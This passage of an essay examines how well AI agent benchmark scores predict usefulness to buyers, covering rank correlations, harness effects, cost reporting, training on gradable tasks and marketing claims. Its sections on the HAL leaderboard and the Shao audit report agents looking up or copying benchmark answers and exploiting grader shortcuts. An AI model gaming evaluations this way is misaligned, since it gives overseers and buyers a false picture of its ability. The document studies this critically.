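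Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues often disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. The grader can be right when they disagree. A customer may be satisfied with a conversation and not notice that the agent has changed the wrong order, and an agent can pass by correctly refusing a request, which leaves the customer without what they wanted.

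Both studies relied mainly on a single agent, so they show that simulated customers distort scores, but not whether this distortion changes how agents rank. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

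## Whether benchmark rankings help users choose a product

A benchmark that overstates every agent's success can still help a buyer choose between agents at similar prices if it ranks them correctly. If the prices differ, the buyer also needs to know whether the best agent is good enough to justify the extra cost.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. The most common version, Spearman's ρ, uses the difference d between each agent's two ranks. For n agents without ties:

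$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2)}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In this invented example, two companies rank the same five agents by how often their staff accept the agents' work.

| Agent | Benchmark rank | Rank at company X | Rank at company Y |
|---|---|---|---|
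| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

At both companies the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. If each company buys the benchmark's top agent, Y gets the best one for its staff and X gets the second best. Errors anywhere in the ranking lower ρ, but a buyer loses only from errors near the top. How much X loses depends on how much better B is than A for its staff, which ranks don't show.

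### A competition with hidden tests

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition held in late 2025 that tested whether rankings carry over to new questions. The 149 teams that registered were to build agents that answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which repairs to a chiller could be done together. Most of the researchers who wrote the paper work at IBM, which develops the benchmark.

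The competition compared different harnesses around one model, Llama-3-70B, which every team had to use. On the planning track, teams changed the instructions for drawing up a plan, and on the execution track they changed the code that carries out a fixed plan. Teams could see their scores on 11 public-phase questions but not the questions themselves. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden questions. Only 24 named teams scored above zero, and 11 were ranked on both tracks.

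| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with both scores | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54% | 55% |
| Average hidden score | 43% | 53% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. But 13 entries can't establish that. A standard approximation for the interval around a correlation is:

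$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With ρ = −0.13 and n = 13, the interval in the table runs from a fairly strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one. If the observed correlation had been zero, the organisers would have needed about 97 entries to show that the true correlation was within 0.2 of zero.

The paper also gives a second figure for planning, 0.62, with a p-value of 0.04. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship.) The p-value would be about 0.004 with 20 entries and 0.04 with 11, so the 0.62 probably covers only the 11 teams ranked on both tracks. With so few teams, its interval would run from 0.03 to 0.89, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.69 means very little.

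Chance could explain much of the reshuffling on the execution track. Each question was worth nine points, and there were only five different public scores. An agent that would succeed on 55% of such questions overall would typically score about 15 points too high or too low on a set of 11. The team that led the public test fell from 73% to 45%, a difference of three questions. Since all the entries used the same model and the same plans, they may also have been about equally good, in which case even a fair test would have ranked them almost at random.

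The official ranking also depended on the scoring formula. The organisers meant one measure to count for 10% of each track's score, but they left it on a scale of 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. The official winner came first in 44% of the 80 combinations of scale and track weights that the researchers tried.

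The hidden questions were similar to the public ones. One public question asked for a summary of a machine's events in June 2020, and the hidden version asked for the first week of that month. A high correlation would have shown that the rankings stayed similar when the questions were reworded, but the same organisers wrote and graded both sets, and no chiller operators judged the answers.

### Ranking agents by how well their results carry over

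*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, in which Patel and colleagues use the competition as evidence, proposes replacing the average score with one that penalises unstable agents:

$$PV = \alpha \times \text{average score} - \beta \times \text{spread of ranks} - \gamma \times \text{spread of task scores}$$

The spread of ranks comes from three tests: new tasks of the same kind, tasks on another type of equipment, and reworded tasks with irrelevant details added. The researchers haven't settled the weights α, β and γ or run the experiment. They list four conditions their position has to meet, one of which is that the rank correlation with the original tasks stays below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.

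The execution result meets that threshold, since the whole interval lies below 0.85. But a short test whose scores depend heavily on luck would also produce a low correlation, even if the agents' abilities carried over perfectly. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare ranks on two random sets of the original questions. If those two sets of ranks disagreed almost as much as the public and hidden ranks, the problem would be the length of the test.

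The last term in the formula also gives odd results when tasks are scored only as pass or fail. Patel and colleagues measure it by the interquartile range, the difference between the scores one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. An agent that passes 70% of tasks has a range of 1, while one that passes 20% has a range of 0 and receives no penalty.

A buyer would still benefit from knowing whether an agent's rank holds on other tasks. But the paper says it has no data on what happens after a company starts using an agent, such as how often operators override it or how many false alarms it raises.

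### Why rankings look more stable in other studies

Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found that ranks held up better than scores. When the agents being predicted ran in a harness missing from the earlier data, the best method of choosing tasks still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

These results are more favourable than the competition's for several reasons. The benchmarks had between 45 and 307 tasks. The agents used many different models, so their abilities varied more. The full set of tasks included the selected ones, so an agent that was lucky on the selected tasks gained in both rankings.

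Rankings agree less when the tasks come from different benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites work by Bandel and colleagues that found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 across six benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.85, a buyer could use one benchmark to choose an agent for another kind of work with some confidence, but with 0.32 the choice would be little better than guessing.

A benchmark that ranks 90% of pairs of agents correctly may still not be enough for a buyer. The pairs it ranks incorrectly are likely to be agents of similar ability, and a buyer's shortlist usually consists of such agents.

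### Everyday tasks in five harnesses

*ShellBench* (November 2026) shows how this affects a choice between current products. Koc, Washikar and colleagues started with more than 10 million requests that people had sent to personal AI assistants and agreed to share. They grouped similar requests, had a language model describe each group, and asked developers to build tasks from the descriptions. The 100 tasks include choosing a restaurant for a group and reconciling freight charges. A typical workspace holds 188 files, some of them out of date or contradictory.

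The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort and with three attempts each. One model couldn't run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, passing 62.5% of attempts, and GPT-6 Luna had the worst, at 18.8%. The table lists the four highest-scoring models.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Carbon |
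|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 54.6% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 58.7% |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the harness had little effect, which is true across all the models but less so among the five best. Across all the models, the harnesses' averages differed by only 2.4 points, while the models' averages differed by 44. Among the five best, the harness accounted for 16.5% of the variation in scores, and moving a model from its worst harness to its best typically raised its score by about ten points. Three different models each ranked first in at least one harness.

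The rank correlation between model scores in the Pi and Claude Code harnesses is 0.81 across all 12 models but exactly 0 across the four in the table. A buyer could rely on the ranking to avoid GPT-6 Luna, but to choose among the leaders, they would need results for the harness they intend to use. Even those results could mislead, because a different set of 100 tasks could easily reverse a lead of a point or two. With scores this close, price may be a better basis for choosing a model, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a sixth as much per attempt as GPT-6 Astra.

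Some of the differences between harnesses probably come from faults that a developer could fix. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, but in 19% of its Claude Code runs it appears to have left no files to grade.

The rankings also depend on how strict the grader is. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files behind the decision, which the request had asked for. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) defends the all-or-nothing standard because one missing requirement can make work unusable. The standard is reasonable for a payment report but harsh for a dinner reservation. When the researchers removed the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, the Codex harness moved from fourth place to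 first, while GPT-6 Astra still led the models with 74.7%.

More than half of the grading criteria concern safety, such as not revealing a private calendar entry in a reply to a clinic. GPT-6 Astra failed at least one of these safety criteria in 9.4% of runs and Gemini 4 Carbon in 20.6%, a much larger gap than the one between their pass rates. Of the attempts that met all the other criteria, 9.9% failed on safety. A buyer who gives an agent access to email may care more about its safety failure rate than its overall rank.

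The safety results are less certain than the pass rates. Some safety criteria partly test completeness. For example, nearly 80% of attempts at one task failed a criterion about arranging cover for a child's school pickup, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup failed automatically. People who checked a sample of the grader's verdicts confirmed 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures.

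Several of the people and companies involved had an interest in the results. The lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness was one of the five tested and had the highest average, by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Parsewave, which employs many of the other authors, has built training tasks for AI companies, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the computing. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the ranked models, helped design and screen the tasks and graded 90 of the 100. Its verdicts on individual criteria matched people's 89.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.75), but nobody checked whether it graded its own work more leniently.

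### Companies that compare scores with live use

Makers of coding tools can compare benchmark ranks with what their customers do. Cursor, which sells a coding agent that runs models from several companies, created its own benchmark, CursorBench, after noticing that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Epoch AI describes the CursorBench tasks as deliberately ambiguous and taken from real Cursor sessions. In one, the agent gets an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the agent notices.

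TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor also runs controlled experiments on its live product. In these experiments, a company randomly assigns users to different models and compares what they do next. Because the users are doing their own work, the results are much closer to usefulness than a benchmark score is, though they can still miss errors that users don't notice.

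Cursor has published a chart comparing models' CursorBench scores with a measure from live use. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a commentary on the chart, Cursor uses it to argue that CursorBench matches users' experience better than other benchmarks do. The figures the commentary reads from the chart don't support this. It gives live results for four models and says that lower is better, which would make the rank correlation between benchmark scores and live performance −0.6. But the commentary may have misread the chart or the direction of its scale, so these figures are poor evidence for or against Cursor's claim.

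Cursor has a commercial interest in CursorBench results because it sells its own models. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%. Anthropic calls Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model, but Anthropic was advertising Claude Fable 5, which had just set a record on CursorBench. Like Cursor, Cognition has a commercial interest in its benchmark, FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues call FrontierCode the most accurate ranking available because its grader makes fewer errors. That should improve the ranking, but it doesn't make the tasks more like a particular buyer's work.

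Market share reflects many people's choices, but it isn't a neutral guide to quality because people also choose agents for their price. A run with GPT-6 Luna on ShellBench cost about 1.4 cents, against $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra, so Luna could become very popular for simple work despite having the lowest score.

The way a buyer sets up an agent can also change the ranking. The Next.js team tests coding agents with and without the web framework's documentation. Without it, Cursor with Composer 2.0 passed 57% of tasks and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 43%. With it, Claude Code led by 75% to 71%. In another framework's tests, increasing only the reasoning effort of a cheap model called Luna raised its score from 73% to about 86% (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Both projects benefit if agents write good code for their frameworks, but neither has an obvious reason to favour one AI company.

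### A test on 30 of one's own tasks

A buyer can use public rankings to rule out clearly weaker agents, then compare the remaining two on real work. The test below is only suitable for tasks that are safe to repeat, which excludes tasks like sending a customer a refund.

1. List the tasks from the past few months that an agent might have done, and draw 30 at random. People who choose from memory tend to pick unusual tasks.
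2. Write each instruction as it would normally be written, and remove the finished work from the files the agents can see.
3. Run both agents on every task, in the harness and with the settings, documents and time limit they would have in ordinary use.
4. Hide which agent produced which result, and have someone who would use the work review both. Change which agent's work they see first from task to task, because checking the first result makes the second quicker to check.
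5. For each result, record whether the reviewer accepts it, how many minutes the check took, and what the run cost.

Suppose the reviewer accepts 20 of agent A's results and 15 of agent B's.

| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 12 | 8 |
| A rejected | 3 | 7 |

A leads by 17 percentage points, but that lead comes from the 11 tasks where the reviewer accepted only one agent's result. A won 8 of these and lost 3. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these tasks, and a split at least this uneven would occur 23% of the time. A would have to win at least 10 of the 11 for that figure to fall below 5%.

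The smallest true difference that such a test will usually detect is roughly:

$$\text{detectable difference} \approx 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{s}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of tasks and s is the share of tasks on which the reviewer accepts only one agent's work, 11/30 in this example. The factor of 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

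| Number of tasks | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 30 | 31 points |
| 100 | 17 points |
| 300 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points |

A buyer whose agents disagreed this often would need about 24,000 tasks to detect the 1.1-point gap between first and third place on ShellBench. Adding tasks helps more than rerunning the same ones, because an agent often gets the same result each time it attempts a given task.

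If the agents cost the same and a buyer has to choose one, it makes sense to take the one that scored higher, even without scientific proof that it is better. When the true difference is 10 points, a buyer who goes by the scores on a 30-task test, and tosses a coin if they tie, will pick the better agent about four times in five. A wrong choice is most likely when the agents are nearly equal, and then it makes little difference.

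The other records can change the decision. Suppose each run of A costs $3 and takes 15 minutes to check, while each run of B costs $1 and takes 9 minutes to check. The reviewer's time is worth $1 a minute, and someone has to redo every rejected task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking, per task | $15 | $9 |
| Running the agent, per task | $3 | $1 |
| Redoing rejected work, if it takes 60 minutes | $20 | $30 |
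| Total | $38 | $40 |
| Total if redoing takes 30 minutes | $28 | $25 |

Agents A and B cost the same if a rejected task takes 48 minutes to redo. A is slightly cheaper if it takes an hour, and B is cheaper if it takes half an hour. The 30 tasks and the accepted results are worth keeping whichever agent the buyer chooses, because a new version of the model or harness may change how the agents rank.

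## How competition for scores changes agents and agent research

A buyer's private list of 30 tasks has an advantage over a public benchmark because nobody is building agents to do well on it. Once a public benchmark becomes well known, researchers report scores on it in papers and companies report them at product launches. Developers then have a reason to train and adjust their agents for similar tasks, and the higher scores draw more attention to the benchmark. If this work improves agents faster on the benchmark than on other tasks, the score becomes a poorer guide to usefulness even though the test hasn't changed.

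SWE-bench became an industry contest. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found that the first entries came from the academics who built the benchmark, and that organisations outside academia began submitting in May and June 2024. By the time of the study, 65% of the submitters to SWE-bench Verified were from industry. In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI listed a top score of 97.0% on that benchmark. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks unchanged, the leading model passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks in which OpenAI's engineers had found serious flaws.

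### Four reasons a score can rise

An agent's score can rise because the agent has become more capable in general, which helps every user. It can also rise because developers trained or adjusted the agent for the kind of task in the benchmark. This narrow tuning is legitimate and helps users who have that kind of task. Contamination can raise the score too, as OpenAI concluded it had on SWE-bench Verified. Finally, the agent can take a shortcut during the run, earning marks without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

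Researchers can partly separate these causes by testing the old and new versions of an agent on other tasks. The figures below are invented.

| | Old version | New version | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own tasks | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| Fresh tasks of the same kind | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Other kinds of work | 50% | 60% | 10 |

Here, about 10 points of the benchmark gain reflect wider ability and 10 reflect narrow tuning. The last 10 come from contamination or from shortcuts that the fresh tasks don't allow. The split is approximate, because a general improvement may help more with some kinds of work than with others.

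### Costly agents and simple baselines

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that leaderboards which rank agents only by accuracy encourage needlessly expensive designs. An agent can often raise its score just by trying again. The paper cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from almost 0% with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

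They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. Three leading agents ran their code on those tests and did something elaborate if it failed. LDB debugged the code, LATS explored alternative solutions, and Reflexion had the model reflect on what had gone wrong. The researchers compared these agents with three much simpler strategies:

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five times.
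- Warming also retries, but makes the model's output more random each time.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Averaged over five runs, warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than one version of LDB and cost less than half as much.

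Many researchers had credited the elaborate agents' accuracy to planning, reflection and debugging. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with any of the three simple strategies, so nobody had shown that these methods did more than extra attempts would. The methods may still help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench. Retrying also requires tests to check each attempt, and many users don't have them.

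The researchers then tuned an agent for cost as well as accuracy on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. It was about as accurate as agents tuned only for accuracy, but cost 53% less to run with GPT-3.5 and 41% less with Llama-3-70B.

A benchmark designed for comparing models can also mislead someone who is building a product. NovelQA presents all its questions about a novel at once, so a model that reads the whole book only has to do so once. An agent that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as that model on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much if readers ask their questions one at a time, as they normally would.

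### Tasks that developers can see in advance

A holdout set is a group of tasks that developers can't see while they build an agent. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the visible ones. They checked 17 agent benchmarks against this rule.

| What the agent should be able to do | What the benchmark should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
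|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples | 1 of 1 |
| One task as conditions change | Examples under changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Different tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Different domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 passed, even though the researchers gave credit for just planning a suitable holdout. Seven had no holdout and no stated plan for one.

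WebArena tests agents on copies of six websites. STeP, once the leading agent on the benchmark, scored 35.8%, more than double the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, the agent found a Reddit user's profile by adding fixed text to the site's address, which would stop working if Reddit changed its address format. This design was sensible for the developers' goal of combining procedures for tasks known in advance, but a company that chose STeP for its score might have found that it did badly on other websites.

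### Leaderboards that show the cost

The Princeton group built its own leaderboard to address some of these problems, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The group ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. They published each agent's cost beside its accuracy and used a language model to help search the run records for suspicious behaviour. They found that some agents had looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found that one harness had leaked test data to the agent, so they discarded its results.

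Ranking agents by accuracy alone can hide large differences in cost, as figures on the website of Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard show. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, two agents tied at 9.2%, but one cost $111.11 to run on the full set of tasks and the other $1.74. On a web-browsing benchmark, the second-place agent cost nine times as much as the winner. These results come from 2025 models, and the Princeton group has stopped adding new ones while it works on measuring reliability.

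Other leaderboards have also started to report costs. Vals AI lists the cost and time per task, though it still ranks models by score. Arena's agent leaderboard reports the price per task measured in users' real sessions. SWE-bench (2025) pointed out that GPT-5-mini scored only about five points below GPT-5, and that anyone could reproduce the cheaper model's result for $18. But the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard gave much less detail than Princeton's about what each run cost when Ndzomga collected data from it.

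An agent's average cost still doesn't show how much it spends on failed attempts. *SWE-Effi* (2025) found that with one combination of harness and model, failed attempts used over four times as many resources as successful ones. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore cost very different amounts to run, depending on how soon they stop failing attempts.

### Why a task with an automatic grader is also a training task

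In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. This requires an instruction, an environment and a grader, which are also the three parts of an automatically graded benchmark. A company that can't get a benchmark's own tasks can build similar ones to train on or buy them from a supplier.

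Kwa argues in METR's note on the limits of time horizons that it is hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance, because its builders would have to make gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training. If companies train agents on thousands of clearly specified programming tasks, a new benchmark of similar tasks will show the full benefit of that training, but a user with vague instructions and an undocumented codebase may get only part of it. Keeping the benchmark secret doesn't solve this problem, because training on similar tasks raises the score even if the agent has never seen the benchmark's own tasks.

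Benchmark builders could add something that agents' training lacks, such as a client who changes the brief halfway through. If they find a way to grade this automatically, companies can use the same idea in training. The benchmark would then become less informative, but agents might get better at dealing with such clients. Competition for scores can therefore benefit users when the tasks are realistic.

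Kwa's argument doesn't show how large the overestimate is. METR had earlier found that agents improved about as much on its messier tasks as on its cleaner ones. This suggests that the benefits of training carried over to some extent, though even the messier tasks had automatic graders.

### Could a company game METR's plot?

The post *how to game the metr plot* applied a similar criticism to METR's time horizons. shash42 counted the 14 tasks of one to four hours and also looked at what such tasks were about. Published descriptions show that most tasks of about this length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. AI companies were already working on both, and OpenAI had said so publicly about its Codex models. shash42 argues that the plot measures what companies are concentrating on anyway, not that they train for it, so its trend probably won't hold for other work.

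Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of those between two and four. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, the model's horizon of about an hour partly reflected the subject of the tasks rather than their length, but six tasks are too few to tell.

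A rough calculation shows how much a company could gain by training for a few of these tasks. The range from one to four hours covers two doublings, so 14 evenly spread tasks give seven per doubling. If an agent passes every task up to its horizon h and fails every longer one, passing k more tasks raises the horizon to about:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h \times 2^{k/7}$$

Solving one more task raises a company's measured horizon by about 10%, and solving two more raises it by 22%, enough to change which company is in the lead. But the company would need to solve seven more to double its horizon, and the best measured horizon more than quadrupled during 2025. Training for individual tasks therefore explains a narrow lead better than it explains the year's progress.

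shash42 also argued that METR's calculation makes an exponential trend almost inevitable, since overall accuracy and an assumed slope are enough to reproduce it. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the trend survived a switch to a very different curve. The employee's explanation was that METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across doublings in length, while models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. One of the original paper's authors rejected some of the post's claims but agreed that the small number of tasks and their distribution were among the main reasons people overrate time horizons.

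METR (2026) enlarged the suite the following month. It added 73 tasks, increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and removed or revised others, including some that were easy to pass by a shortcut. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two older versions of GPT-4 fell. This is some evidence against contamination, because recent models should have done worse on the new suite if companies had trained them for the particular tasks in the old one. It can't rule out narrow tuning, because the new tasks came from the same collection as most of the old ones, and the change in the mix of tasks may have favoured recent models.

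In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original suite carry some risk of contamination. Of the 35 task families that Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions and another ten used public tasks without published solutions. METR's count for the larger suite is much lower, at 34 of 228 tasks with public instructions and solutions. Barry found that leaving those tasks out made little difference for most models, but this doesn't settle Witkin's concern, because some tasks that METR counts as private may have solutions elsewhere on the internet.

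METR also tries to avoid tuning its own set-up to the test. According to its current description of its method, staff choose and adjust the harness on a small set of development tasks, then measure the horizon on a separate set.

### An audit of shortcuts

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for misleading scores in 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. A run usually counted if the benchmark had left a shortcut open, the agent had used it, and the grader had given credit for the result. They also counted runs in which a faulty grader gave credit for invalid work, even if the agent had done nothing to exploit it. They define the inflated part of a score as:

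$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

G is the agent's score on a task with the shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. If an agent scores 0.85 by copying a published answer and 0.40 by working the problem out, G is 0.45.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs with a misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (suspicious runs only) | 106 | 21.7% |
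| SWE-Bench Pro (suspicious runs only) | 130 | 10.8% |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% |
| All others | 1,577 | 2.2% |

Outside the top two benchmarks, only about 4% of runs had a misleading score, even though the researchers had selected a quarter of those runs because they looked suspicious. The audit shows that shortcuts can make particular benchmarks unreliable, but it doesn't justify trusting every agent's score less.

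On Frontier Science, a set of science problems from OpenAI, 67.0% of the runs that passed had misleading scores. Two models made 960 attempts and passed 51% of them. Only 17% of all attempts passed without a misleading score, but the agents might have solved some of the other problems legitimately if they'd had to. The share of passing runs with misleading scores was similar for the two models, at 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6, which suggests that the test's set-up was mainly at fault.

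Most of the misleading passes on Frontier Science came from agents that found the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. Many users would be happy with an agent that did this. The score misleads only users who want to know how the agent would do on a problem nobody has solved yet.

A language model judged the runs, and it missed copying more often than it wrongly flagged genuine solutions. In a check of 53 runs from Frontier Science, it caught 29 of the 38 copied solutions and flagged two of the 12 genuine ones. Shao and colleagues could calculate G in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The 1.00 came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. These cases show how bad the inflation can get, but they don't estimate the average.

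The audit, whose lead authors work at Tencent, found misleading scores in only three of 981 runs on the internal benchmarks it included. Internal benchmarks should have fewer misleading scores, because their answers are less likely to be online, but outsiders can't check the result.

### Whether prestige redirects research

It is harder to show that prestigious benchmarks change what researchers work on. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 79 on another SWE-bench leaderboard, mostly from companies. These counts show that the benchmark attracted a lot of effort, but the same companies might have built coding agents anyway, because programmers pay for them.

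Wang and colleagues call benchmarks a primary driver of agent development. The tasks in their sample of 43 benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which they estimate together account for less than 5% of US employment. Few of the tasks involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. This evidence is only suggestive, because a count of tasks doesn't show how many researchers work on them or why.

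Researchers' own accounts and habits are slightly more direct evidence. shash42, who has also published on long tasks, credits METR's plot with making researchers care more about such tasks. The papers that introduced LDB, LATS and Reflexion didn't report running cost as a main result. That omission would be expected if researchers were competing on accuracy, but it may simply have been customary. Surveys of peer reviewers, or a comparison of what the same research groups worked on before and after a benchmark became prominent, would be better evidence.

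### What shared tests make possible

Despite their criticisms, Kapoor and colleagues say that benchmarks that create a level playing field are the core reason machine learning has progressed rapidly over the past half century. Their own study relied on a shared set of 164 problems, which let them show that simple retries matched elaborate agents. When they reran published agents, they also found that many reported scores were higher than the best of their five runs. Nobody could make such a check if each company demonstrated its agent on tasks it chose itself.

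Rising scores have also come with real gains. In METR's study of code changes, maintainers accepted many more from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from its predecessor, which had a lower test score. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, the automatic grader gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 77.8% in the Claude Code harness. Princeton's researchers then corrected the grading by hand, which raised the score to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved.

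Buyers can trust a model's scores more on benchmarks released after the model, because its developers can't have trained it on those tasks. The developers may still have trained it on similar tasks, and a new benchmark loses this advantage as later models come out.

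## How benchmark scores are used in marketing and investment

Many buyers and investors first see a benchmark score in a launch announcement. The company selling the model chooses the tests, the settings and the rival models for comparison, so accurate scores can still give too favourable an impression.

### The Claude Fable 5.2 launch, line by line

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic also offers vetted organisations the same underlying model with looser safeguards, called Mythos 5.2. The agent results below come from Anthropic's publication *Claude Fable 5.2*. "Best rival" means the higher of the scores listed for OpenAI's and Google's models.

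| Benchmark | New model | Best rival | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes) | 49.1% | 42.8% | Fable at "Xhigh" effort, Google's model at "Medium" |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software) | 69.9% | 65.5% | |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 53.9% | |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 68.1% | |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 61% | Mythos score; each company used different tasks |
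| CVE Rediscovery (software flaws) | 89.6% | none listed | Mythos score |
| WANDR (web search) | 82.1% | none listed | Relaxed scoring |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3% | 81.5% | Offline tasks only, partial credit |
| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robots) | 64.9% | 29.8% | Anthropic ran the test; no Google score |
| AA-Briefcase (office work), rubric | 66.1% | 61.8% | |
| AA-Briefcase, head-to-head rating | 1785 | 1611 | Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 1800 |
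| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 20.8% | Fable at "High" effort; no Google score |

One of the new models came first on 13 of the full table's 15 lines of scores, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. On three of those 13, including a protein-design test, the only other scores are for Anthropic's own models. On a fourth, CyScenarioBench, the companies used different tasks. That leaves nine lines on which the new model beat at least one rival on the same test, which is still a strong result. The missing scores don't necessarily mean that Anthropic hid anything, since Google had given only selected users access to its model.

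The cybersecurity scores don't describe what an ordinary customer gets, because Fable passes many cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) also points to a footnote in which Anthropic, based on its own evaluations, rates the new model "roughly on par with Opus 5.5" at finding vulnerabilities.

The effort setting controls how long a model reasons, which affects both its score and its cost. At High effort, Fable scored 45.3% on FrontierCode for $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% for $12.82. At Max, the highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at Xhigh, the setting in the table. Reporting only a model's best setting also inflates its score slightly. If four settings were equally good and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the highest of the four scores would be about 2 points too high on average.

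The Remote Labor Index result comes closest to measuring usefulness, because people judge whether a client would accept the work. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, and the best result the Center for AI Safety published in July was 15.8%. An increase to 41.3% is too large for a favourable setting alone to explain, though the model still failed most projects.

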